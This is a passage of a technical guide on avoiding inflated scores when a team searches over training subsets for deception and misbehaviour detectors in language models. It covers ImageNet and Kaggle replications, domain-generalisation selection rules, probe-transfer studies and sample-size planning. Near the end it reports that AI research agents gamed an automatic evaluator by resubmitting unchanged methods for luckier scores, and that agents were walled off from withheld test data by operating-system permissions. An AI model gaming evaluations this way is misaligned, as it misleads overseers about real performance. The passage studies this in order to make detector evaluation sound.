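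Recht and colleagues, who measured the ImageNet drop, concluded that test-set reuse was unlikely to have caused it. Roth cites the same drop as evidence that reuse had inflated the original scores. If it had, the newer models, which had been tuned more, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test set came with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

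They attribute the drop to slightly harder images. To check this, they drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos, varying how often human labellers had to agree that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest, and the models did better on the easiest set than on the original test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, argues strongly for reusing test sets, concluding from these replications that the best way to do well on the new test set was seemingly to keep improving on the old one.

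Recht and colleagues could not rule out a loss of accuracy that is roughly the same for every model. They noted that detecting such a loss would probably require new test data from exactly the same source as the original.

Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle come close to providing this. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random, shows competitors their scores on the public part and uses the private part for the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 competitions. In all but one of the 34 that used accuracy, public and private scores were close to equal over the full range of submissions, and the exception had a split that wasn't truly random.

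Selection should matter most among the submissions with the highest public scores. Roelofs and colleagues found some larger gaps there, though typically of less than one point. Using statistical tests, they also found more large gaps than chance would produce, particularly among these top submissions, but the test sets were often so big that even tiny gaps counted as significant.

Later work mostly agrees. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) examines six contests and finds no substantial overfitting to validation sets that competitors had used many times. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, although both can vary considerably. But *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson physics contest in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the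 public ranking, and finished eighth. The top ten were close together, so a little luck could move a team several places.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of a measured lead is real. That share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread in true quality and e is the spread in individual errors. If a new test set were as hard as the old one, the share would equal the slope in a plot of new scores against old ones.

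ImageNet's original evaluation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of only 0.19 points. The models in the replication ranged from below 40% to above 80%. Even if s were 5 points, luck would lower the slope by less than 0.002, far too little for Recht and colleagues to notice. In the detector example, where s and e are both about 0.015, the slope would be about one half.

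The size of the test set matters most here. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates that one could score 257,397 models on those 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every measured accuracy would be within one point of the true value. This assumes that the models have a true accuracy of 75.6% and were chosen without looking at the test data. On the set of 100 lies and 100 honest responses, a single detector's score would be off by more than 0.01 about 77% of the time.

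Overfitting on small datasets has also been reported in other settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews earlier work in which scores frequently fell from validation to test, especially on datasets of about 1,000 examples or fewer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting on small samples even with the Ladder, a leaderboard method designed to prevent it.

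Mania and colleagues suggested that benchmarks also last because models are similar. Among 66 ImageNet models, pairs were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For models of equal accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which would reduce the inflation by roughly a third. Mania and colleagues themselves calculated that this similarity lets a test set support about four times as many models. That benefit is smaller than it sounds because inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates.

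Real differences between candidates also reduce the inflation, and they probably explain many of the zeros in Zhang and Zhao's results. The ImageNet replication compared models that were far apart, so it is weak evidence about searches among close competitors.

In theory, the inflation also depends on whether the search is adaptive, meaning that earlier test scores influence which candidates are tried next. Mania and colleagues note that the error for k candidates fixed in advance grows like √((log k)/n), where n is the number of test examples. If the search is adaptive, the bias can be as large as √(k/n). The 255 subsets are fixed in advance, while dropping one behaviour at a time is adaptive. The benchmarks suggest that the bias rarely comes near the worst case in practice.

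### Where a search over behaviours falls

A detector evaluation has far less data than the benchmarks that showed little inflation. The standard error of one AUROC is 0.034 on the example set of 200 responses. The standard error of accuracy is 0.0056 on Zhang and Zhao's median classification dataset and 0.0019 on ImageNet.

However, the candidates in a subset search share much of their training data, which should make their errors similar. If Zhang and Zhao's threefold reduction applied to the 255 detectors, the inflation would fall from 0.097, the value for independent errors, to about 0.03. This estimate is rough because Zhang and Zhao's candidates came from different model families. Their errors and true quality probably both varied more than those of detectors trained with a single recipe. More varied errors raise the inflation, while larger differences in true quality lower it.

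Roelofs and colleagues treated two Kaggle competitions as outliers, and these are the two most like a detector evaluation. Both had substantial gaps between public and private scores among the top submissions. One had only 90 public test examples. The other had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people. Excluding these competitions makes sense in a study of typical ones. But an evaluation with thousands of responses from four behaviours also has many examples from few sources, so the reassuring result for Kaggle as a whole doesn't carry over to it.

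The stable ranking on ImageNet is not much reassurance either. Recht and colleagues tried to match the old images closely, and the new ones were harder for every model. But a new behaviour can be harder for detectors trained on some subsets than on others, as the uneven transfer in Hopkins and colleagues' study suggests. Two detectors trained on different behaviours could therefore easily swap places on a new behaviour, even if their ranking is stable on new responses from the old behaviours.

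None of the studies in this section measured misbehaviour detectors. The detector studies described earlier measured transfer between behaviours, not how far the score of the best subset found by a search falls on new data. The formulas need three values for training subsets that these studies don't provide, so the figures used here are assumptions: 0.8 for the correlation between the detectors' errors, 0.015 for the spread in their true quality, and 0.06 for τ, the variation in how well a subset suits a particular behaviour.

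A team that runs a subset search could measure part of the inflation with little extra work by copying Zhang and Zhao's design. It would score all 255 detectors on a second set of responses from the same scenario, then take the detector that scored highest on the first set and compare its two scores. The difference would be one estimate of the inflation from sampling responses. To measure the inflation from sampling behaviours, the team would need several more behaviours that it had not used in the search.

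## How to choose a subset without the test behaviours

Selection inflation disappears if a team chooses the subset without using the test behaviours' labels. There are several ways to do this, which differ in how many detectors the team must train and how many labelled behaviours it must give up. The least demanding is to choose a subset without searching over candidates.

### Fixing the subset in advance

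The team writes down which behaviours it will train on, trains one detector and scores it once on the test behaviours. With only one candidate, selection cannot inflate the score. The team also keeps all the labelled behaviours outside the test set available for training.

The simplest choice is to train on everything, although Hopkins and colleagues found that pooling did not help on unseen lie types. *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates how mentally demanding a person's task is, compares pooled training with single sources on targets left out of both training and model selection. The pooled model was significantly better than the best single source in only one of eight comparisons, and significantly worse on a driving task. But a team without target labels can't tell which single source is best, and pooling at least protects it from relying on one that transfers badly.

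A written rule can be more selective, for example by limiting the training data to the type of deception that the team expects to face. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests something close to this with 16 probes, each aimed at one type of deception, and a synthetic dataset for each type. The matching probe beat a baseline probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. It was among the top three on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. The rule is therefore useful, but on the other eight datasets at least three other probes did better. It also requires the team to know the type of deception in advance.

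The same approach works for other choices, such as which layer to read. A layer chosen this way may make a poor detector, but the choice doesn't inflate its score. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) took two depths from earlier work, 20% and 66% of the way through the network, instead of searching all layers. For its logistic probe, using the deeper layer raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on a game in which the model must convince the user of something false, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts.

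A team has to fix its rule for choosing the subset before it sees any results on the test behaviours, including other people's. For example, a team might train on ability denial to catch a new kind of sandbagging because Hopkins and colleagues saw transfer from ability denial to chess sandbagging. If it then tested on the same chess data, it would be reusing the result that suggested the choice.

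### Selecting without target data

A team can also compare many candidates, as long as it ranks them without labels from the target. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars, does this for deception probes, although it selects directions in the activations rather than training behaviours.

Yoo and Skapars trained probes on 172 deceptive and 59 honest role-play responses from the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested the probes on other scenarios. In Insider Trading Report, a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Sandbagging, the model follows an instruction to underperform on some tasks.

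Yoo and Skapars computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained a new probe on those alone.

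| Probe trained on role-play data | Target labels used to select? | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the judge | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge's selection closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. If the two probes' errors are independent, these gains are about 3.5 and 1.7 standard errors by the Hanley and McNeil formula. Shared errors would make both gains more certain. The Insider Trading Report gain is therefore hard to attribute to sampling error, but the Sandbagging gain is suggestive at best.

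The judge was better than chance at finding components that transfer, but it missed some. Five components appeared in the greedy selections for more than one target, and the judge gave three of them the top rating. One of those three separates denials and deflections from detailed answers. The judge described another of the five as a contrast between medical or leave language and project language, and rated it only 3. Simpler criteria did worse. When Yoo and Skapars ranked components by their weight in the role-play probe, the new probe transferred about as well as one trained on all the activations.

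*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) takes its directions from a model playing harmless and harmful personas, and also reports better transfer than with raw activations. In a similar approach that Yoo and Skapars did not test, a team could select behaviours by asking a judge model to read examples from each training dataset and rate whether the difference between lies and honest responses would carry over to other settings.

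Target labels can also influence the choice of subset through the design of the criterion. If a researcher rewrites the judge's prompt until the target scores improve, the subset depends on the target labels even though the judge never received them. Yoo and Skapars don't report whether they fixed the prompt and the cutoff before scoring the targets.

### What the greedy score estimates

The greedy search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on the target. It stops when the best addition raises AUROC by no more than 0.001. The probe's weights always come from role-play data, so the target labels affect only the choice of components. On Insider Trading Report, the search added 15 components on average, which takes roughly 1,480 comparisons.

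Yoo and Skapars cross-validated this search. They chose components using four fifths of the target examples, scored the resulting probe on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. No example was used both to choose a probe and to score it. They still call the result "an upper bound on transfer performance, not an unbiased OOD estimate".

This is because the examples that guided the search came from the same scenario as the examples in the score. Cross-validation removes the luck in individual responses, ε_kj, but keeps the fit to this scenario, f_kj. So 0.929 is a fair estimate for a team that already has about 49 labelled deceptive responses from the insider-trading scenario, but a team facing a scenario with no labels should expect a lower score.

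For a later comparison, Yoo and Skapars ran the greedy search on each whole target dataset to get one stable set of components. Those scores are also inflated at the response level, because the search and the evaluation used the same examples.

### Selection rules in domain generalisation

Researchers in domain generalisation, who train classifiers on several sources of data (domains) and test them on a new one, have long debated this problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven image datasets, using a testbed called DomainBed. They argued that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, which requires assumptions about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They therefore considered an algorithm incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. By the same argument, "train on the best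 subset" is incomplete until it includes a way to find that subset without the test labels.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation holds out some examples from every training domain, pools them, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model for each training domain, leaving that domain out and scoring the model on it. The settings with the best average win, and the final model trains on all the domains. This assumes that training and test domains are draws from a common population of domains.
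- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 such queries per algorithm and did not consider the result a valid benchmark score.

The choice of selection rule can decide which algorithm looks best. Colored MNIST is a set of digit images in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. On it, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% with training-domain validation, 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.2% with the oracle. Ordinary training scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation therefore beat ordinary training by 11.7 points with oracle selection but trailed it by 0.2 points with training-domain validation.

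Averaged over all seven datasets, ordinary training scored 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% with the oracle. Leave-one-domain-out did worst even though it imitates the real task most closely. Most of the 3.2-point gap between it and training-domain validation comes from Colored MNIST, and without that dataset the gap shrinks to 0.8 points.

The oracle's advantage in these results comes from selecting with knowledge of the test domain, as with the cross-validated greedy search. Luck in individual images doesn't explain it, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on 20% of each test domain and scored on the other 80%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between oracle selection and ordinary validation as possible leakage, and recommends using several test domains at once because it is harder to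 fit them all. That reduces the error from any one domain, but the selection still uses test labels.

Other researchers have kept these options and added variants. *WOODS* (2022) proposes a more limited oracle for time-series data, which still queries the test domain once per training run. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside one environment only for selection. According to *HAROOD* (2025), most studies of activity recognition from wearable sensors use training-domain validation, which may choose badly when the test domain differs from the training domains.

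Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better selection rule could be designed, and developed one on two image benchmarks. The rule shortlists the 16 of 64 configurations with the best pooled validation scores. For each of these, it subtracts the standard deviation across domains from the leave-one-domain-out average, then picks the configuration with the highest result. Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to two new benchmarks with 14 test domains in total. Compared with plain pooled validation, the rule changed accuracy by +0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), doing better on five domains and worse on nine.

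All 14 of the rule's choices had better leave-one-domain-out scores than the configurations they replaced, but only five did better on the target. Zaveri suggests that the available domains may not represent the shift to the target. Noise is another possible cause, since the sign of the difference changed with the random seed of the final training run in 11 of the 14 comparisons. Such rules could still help, because the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain, but the study shows why a rule needs testing on benchmarks that its designer hasn't used. When Zaveri chose among ten rules using three benchmarks and tested the choice on the fourth, average accuracy was 0.425 points lower than with pooled validation.

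Both rules that avoid test labels have an additional problem when used to choose a training subset. If the team scores each subset on held-out examples of the behaviours in that subset, a subset of easy behaviours will score highest. If it scores every subset on examples of all eight behaviours, the full set has an advantage because it is the only one that includes them all. Leave-one-domain-out has the first problem too, because it scores a subset of three behaviours and a different subset of four on different data. A fair comparison scores every candidate subset on the same behaviours, none of which appear in any candidate.

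### Dividing the behaviours

Suppose the team now has 12 labelled behaviours. It puts six in a training pool and keeps three for selection and three for testing. It trains a detector on each of the 63 non-empty subsets of the pool, scores all 63 detectors on the selection behaviours, and picks the one with the highest average score. It then scores that detector on the test behaviours. Selection doesn't inflate this test score, because the test labels had no influence on the choice.

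Splitting the examples within each behaviour would leave more behaviours for training, but it would test the detector only on behaviours it had already seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the difference this makes for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out one at a time. Across four language models, the gap between cross-validation and leaving out whole datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

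The official test sets were held out in the usual sense, but their examples came from the same sources as the training data. A classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Many datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying the source was often enough to give the right label. Datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps between accuracy on the official test set and accuracy when the probe was trained without that dataset. On one of them, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

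Part of the gap may come from the scale of the scores. A dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of probes trained on different data, and differences in scale between probes lower the pooled AUROC. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats the procedure with 29 datasets and five probe designs, and reports several datasets on which every design failed badly at a fixed threshold. Accuracy on one of them was below 3%, which the paper attributes to an extreme shift in the scores.

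Splits within a dataset are still useful for measuring response-level luck. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* chooses the best of its 16 probes on half of each dataset, then ranks them again on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. This is good evidence that the choice is stable within a dataset, but both halves contain the same behaviour, so it isn't evidence about a new one.

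Research on lies told by people has a similar weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports that researchers evaluated 47% of the published models with cross-validation but only 24% on an independent sample.

Dividing by behaviour can still put related behaviours in both groups. If ability denial is in the pool and chess sandbagging is in the test group, the test is easier than a really new behaviour would be. The team should keep closely related datasets in the same group, including variants of one behaviour and datasets built with the same templates. Fomin cautions that leaving out one dataset at a time understates how much performance will drop in deployment when the datasets share a methodology.

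### Rotating the division

With a single division, the test score depends on only three behaviours. Using the earlier assumption that the fit between a subset and a behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.06, the behaviour-level error is 0.06/√3 = 0.035. Rotating the roles lets all 12 behaviours serve as test behaviours. The team divides them into four groups of three, A to D:

| Round | Training pool | Selection | Test |
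|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C | D |
| 2 | B and C | D | A |
| 3 | C and D | A | B |
| 4 | D and A | B | C |

Each round repeats the whole search, with 63 fits, one choice and one test, so four rounds need 252 fits. Each group belongs to two pools, so the team can reuse the detectors trained on its seven subsets and save 28 fits. The team can also swap the selection and test groups within each round, which gives four more choices and four more tests without training more detectors.

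This is nested cross-validation with behaviours in place of examples. Averaging over 12 test behaviours reduces the behaviour-level error to about 0.017, or somewhat more because the rounds share data.

The average over the four rounds measures the selection procedure rather than any single subset. No subset could be selected in all four rounds, because rounds 1 and 3 share no training behaviours. The average estimates the performance a team should expect if it takes six behaviours like these, uses three others to choose among their subsets, and applies the chosen subset to new behaviours.

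To produce a detector for use, the team runs the procedure once more without a test group, for example with nine behaviours in the pool and three for selection, which requires 511 fits. The rotated average only approximates how well this final detector will do, because its pool is larger than the pools in the rotation. Scoring the detector itself requires a fresh test set.

The rotation also gives an uninflated estimate of the gain the team wanted to report. Each round's 63 candidates include the detector trained on all six behaviours in the pool. Subtracting that detector's test score from the winner's gives the gain from searching, which can be averaged over the 12 test behaviours. This gain can be negative, unlike a gain measured on the same evaluation set that was used for the search.

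### Keeping the choice inside the loop

Cross-validation prevents an inflated score only if the team chooses the subset again in each round, without using the behaviours held out in that round. Suppose the team instead trains a detector on each of the 4,094 subsets that contain some but not all of the 12 behaviours, scores each detector on the behaviours its subset leaves out, and reports the highest average. That average is inflated because the team used the labels of all 12 behaviours to pick it. The result still looks like leave-one-behaviour-out evaluation, because no detector is scored on a behaviour it trained on.

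In a comparison of four language models, Fomin chose the layer and token position with the best accuracy on left-out datasets for each model, then reported the AUROC on those same datasets. This probably inflated the AUROC only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the final layer scored 81.8% and another layer scored 82.3%, and Fomin still used the final layer for the main analysis. Any inflation would also make the gap between cross-validation and left-out datasets look smaller, so it doesn't weaken the paper's main claim.

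To check a design, the team can ask, for each test behaviour, whether changing its labels could have changed which detector was scored on it. If so, the subset was chosen outside the loop, using labels that should have been held out. The same check applies to the layer, the stopping point and any other setting.

### When searching is worth the cost

Both the single division and the rotation leave only half the behaviours for training. The choice of subset is also noisy because it rests on only three selection behaviours. Zaveri identifies similar problems in leave-one-domain-out selection, where each trial model trains on fewer domains than the final one and the winner can depend on a few noisy domain scores.

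We can estimate how much the search could gain using the formulas from the earlier example. With 200 responses per behaviour, the response-level error of each comparison was 0.0154. Over three selection behaviours, the combined error is √((0.06² + 0.0154²)/3) = 0.036. If the true quality of the subsets has a standard deviation of 0.015, the winner of the 63 subsets is expected to be truly better than the average subset by only 0.014.

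In the earlier example, the detector trained on all behaviours was 0.020 better than the average subset. If the same is true of a detector trained on all six behaviours in the pool, the winner would be about 0.006 worse than that detector, which the team could have had without searching. The winner would also have given up the other six behaviours. If the subsets differ twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.030, the expected real lead rises to 0.045 and the search is probably worthwhile.

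The team can use the rotation to estimate this standard deviation. For each pool, it scores all 63 detectors on both of the groups outside the pool and computes the covariance between the two sets of averages. Luck in the responses and fit to particular behaviours differ between the groups, so on average the covariance reflects only the variance in the subsets' general quality. With the values assumed here, the correlation would be about 0.15. If the measured correlation is close to zero, the team has little to gain from a search and should train on all 12 behaviours. That decision would use every label the team has, so it would need new behaviours to test the resulting detector.

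## How to test the chosen detector on a fresh out-of-distribution set

However the team picks its subset, it ends up with one detector that it believes is better than the one trained on all eight behaviours. To check this, it needs a final comparison on data that influenced none of its earlier choices. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze both detectors. The team saves the subset, weights, layer and threshold of the winner and of the baseline, and changes none of them afterwards.
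2. Write down the comparison, including the metric, how to average over behaviours, how to calculate the uncertainty and what would justify excluding data.
3. Obtain behaviours or scenarios that played no part in any choice, and check their labels before running either detector.
4. Score the winner and the baseline once, on the same responses.
5. Report the result, whatever it is, for each behaviour as well as on average.

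The team should test the saved weights if it plans to deploy them. If its claim is about the subset, it should instead retrain both detectors a fixed number of times, with seeds chosen in advance, and report the averages.

The metric needs to be chosen in advance because a detector can score much better on one metric than on another. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an example from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. On one of the contest's two validation datasets, a baseline that used a language model as a judge had a mean AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.821. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest responses, so it depends on the threshold. A team that chooses its metric after seeing the scores can pick the one that makes its detector look better. Setting the threshold on the new data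 also biases the accuracy upwards, because it fits another parameter to the test labels.

Scoring a plain prompted model on the same set gives a useful baseline, because Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models with only a prompt often beat fine-tuned detectors on unfamiliar lies. The chosen detector could therefore beat the all-eight detector and still not be worth using.

### Fresh and out-of-distribution are different properties

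Whether data is out-of-distribution depends on how it relates to the training data. Whether it is fresh depends on what the team has already done with it. The team could test its winner on four kinds of data:

| Test data | Out-of-distribution? | Fresh? | What the winner's score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 responses used in the search | Yes | No | Nothing without a correction, because it is too high |
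| New responses from the eight training behaviours | No | Yes | Performance on familiar behaviours |
| New responses from the searched scenario | Yes | Only the responses | Performance on that scenario |
| Responses from a new behaviour | Yes | Yes | Performance on a behaviour that influenced no choice |

The original 400 responses are still out-of-distribution, since their scenario is not in the training data, but they are no longer fresh because the team has already consulted them 255 times.

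Published evaluations often mix these cases. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* picks the probe with the best average performance on 50 held-out responses from each of three evaluation datasets. The remaining responses in those datasets are new, but the probe was chosen using examples of the same behaviours. The other seven of the paper's ten evaluation datasets were not used to pick the probe, so they give better evidence about transfer.

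### How a set stops being fresh

The most obvious way to lose a test set's freshness is to rerun the test after a disappointing score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports similar behaviour by AI agents that were looking for training methods to reduce misbehaviour in a model. An automatic evaluator scored each method on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

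A team can bias the test without meaning to cheat, for example by deciding that the first sample was unrepresentative and collecting another. Suppose the chosen detector is no better than the baseline and the team scores both on 100 lies and 100 honest responses. Luck alone produces a gain of 0.03 or more about 8% of the time. If the team draws up to three samples and stops when it sees such a gain, the chance rises to 23%.

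Dropping a difficult dataset also inflates the average gain. If the gains on three new behaviours are 0.06, 0.04 and −0.01, the average is 0.03, but leaving out the last one raises it to 0.05. A team sometimes has a good reason to exclude a dataset, such as wrong labels, but it should look for such problems before it has any scores. Before including a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses from it to check that the labels were correct and the responses showed the target behaviour.

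The new data may also be too similar to the old. If the team reuses its old templates to write new scenarios, or gives the same language model the same prompt to get more examples, the detector may rely on wording that both sets share. Even if nobody has scored the new responses, the templates behind them already influenced the choice of subset. It is safer for people who haven't seen the search results to build the new set with their own prompts. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a 2026 call for proposals for a contest in which other teams build the detectors, offers teams a $10,000 stipend, and possibly $15,000 more, to build datasets of on-policy lies (lies that the tested model itself wrote).

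Even a varied test set stops being fresh once someone develops against it. During Aletheia's Quest, teams could submit a detector to the public leaderboard every 30 minutes, while the organisers kept a separate test set hidden for the final ranking. EleutherAI's two researchers and their coding agents produced around 290 detector modules in about a month. They found that the leaderboard became less useful for choosing between methods as scores neared the ceiling. Two submissions could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception.

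EleutherAI therefore assembled a broader collection of 28 datasets with 6,168 rows, covering secret keeping, sandbagging, hidden traits and other behaviours. It has released the collection so that others can develop detectors against it. Anyone who does so is using the collection as a selection set and will need different data for the final test.

### How many responses the comparison needs

The comparison depends on the difference between two AUROCs, so luck that both detectors share cancels. If each AUROC has standard error σ, from the Hanley and McNeil formula, and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

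σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With an AUROC of 0.75 and 100 responses of each kind, σ is 0.034. With the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference is 0.034 × √0.4 = 0.022. The table shows what this means for a gain of 0.03, treating the test behaviours as fixed.

| Lies and honest responses, each | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval if the measured gain is 0.03 | Chance that a true gain of 0.03 gives an interval above zero |
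|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 | −0.013 to 0.073 | 28% |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.009 to 0.051 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.017 to 0.043 | 99% |

With 100 of each, the test would usually miss a real gain of 0.03. A team that got an inconclusive result would be tempted to rerun the test, so it should work out the sample size before collecting data.

The team should base its sample-size calculation on the smallest gain that would change its decision, rather than on the 0.05 gain from its search. Only about 0.034 of that gain was likely to be real even on the searched scenario, and the gain on new behaviours may be smaller. To detect a gain of 0.01 about 80% of the time, the team would need roughly 3,700 lies and 3,700 honest responses.

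Honest responses are usually easier to collect than lies, but they can't make up for a shortage of lies. With 100 lies and an unlimited number of honest responses, the standard error of the difference falls only from 0.022 to 0.018.

The sample size needed also depends on the correlation. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the team would need about 1,000 of each kind, rather than 400, for the same precision. The winner and the baseline share only three training behaviours, so 0.8 may be too high. For planning, the team can estimate the correlation by resampling its old evaluation set, even though that set is no longer suitable for measuring the gain.

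These numbers also assume that the responses are independent. Chen and colleagues required at least 25 independently graded examples per benchmark, and counted a template-generated set by its scenarios rather than its rows. To see why, suppose 1,000 lies come from 50 scenarios, with 20 variants of each, and a detector's scores within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208 lies.

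### Why several new behaviours are worth more

To claim a general improvement, a team also has to treat the behaviours as a sample. Suppose the winner's true gain over the baseline varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.06, which would follow from the earlier assumption about fit if the two detectors' fits had a correlation of 0.5.

If the team uses 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest responses from one new behaviour, the standard error of its estimate of the general gain is √(0.06² + 0.007²) = 0.060, where 0.06 is the error from sampling behaviours and 0.007 is the error from sampling responses. If it spreads the same 2,000 responses over ten behaviours, the error from sampling behaviours falls to 0.06/√10 = 0.019 and the error from sampling responses stays at 0.007, so the total is 0.020. This is a reduction of two thirds, although building ten scenarios takes more work than building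 one.

The uncertainty should be calculated from the spread of the gains across behaviours. For the three gains of 0.06, 0.04 and −0.01, the average is 0.03 and its standard error is 0.021. With only three behaviours, the 95% interval from a t-distribution is wide, from −0.06 to 0.12. If the team had 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest responses for each behaviour and treated the behaviours as fixed, the interval would be 0.022 to 0.038. Both intervals are correct, but the narrow one applies only to these three behaviours, while the wide one is for the average gain over all the behaviours they represent.

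Under these assumptions, reliably detecting a general gain of 0.03 would take about 36 new behaviours. Most teams can't collect that many, so the fresh test will usually support a claim only about the behaviours it included. Rotating the labelled behaviours through the test role, as described earlier, gives a better estimate of the search procedure's average gain. The fresh test then checks the particular detector the team intends to use.

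The new behaviours also need to differ from one another. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among all five types of statement they tested, so a team that used those five types as its new behaviours would learn little more than from one.

Results for individual behaviours matter because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes during the contest and often saw an encouraging score on development data drop to chance on a held-out dataset. It later ran five of these probes on its wider collection of datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but gave lies significantly lower deception scores than honest responses on at least one other. A test on a single new behaviour could easily have missed these failures.

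### A benchmark withheld from automated researchers

In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues show how to keep a test set out of reach during a very large search. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks, and they could see each other's results. A search of this kind scored about 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the best score upwards.

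For each failure they withheld another benchmark, which had to meet two criteria:

- It had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks in the search. Lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie, for example, count as different mechanisms, and a method that fixes one may not fix the other.
- It had to come from a different distribution, such as another dataset, a new set of scenarios or a different task format.

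For deception, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. The withheld benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models other incentives to deceive. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld data came from benchmarks the agents were already optimising, but used different games or a different regulation. Those two tests are less demanding because the old and new data probably share a format.

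Chen and colleagues used operating-system permissions to keep the agents from reading the withheld data, which belonged to a separate user account. The evaluator returned only aggregate scores. Each agent also had to describe its method before training. The system later posted this description unchanged beside the result, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards.

On all ten failures, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

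Chen and colleagues then used the same withheld benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further. They point out that this turned the benchmarks into validation sets, and they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns, for the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

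These results show that the training methods worked, but not that the best-scoring method was better than an ordinary one from the same search. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this for two failures by auditing methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the error. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. With only four methods per failure, the audits can't rule out a small benefit from choosing a higher-ranked method. The detector team must therefore compare its winner with the all-eight detector, because beating an untrained classifier would show only that training helps.

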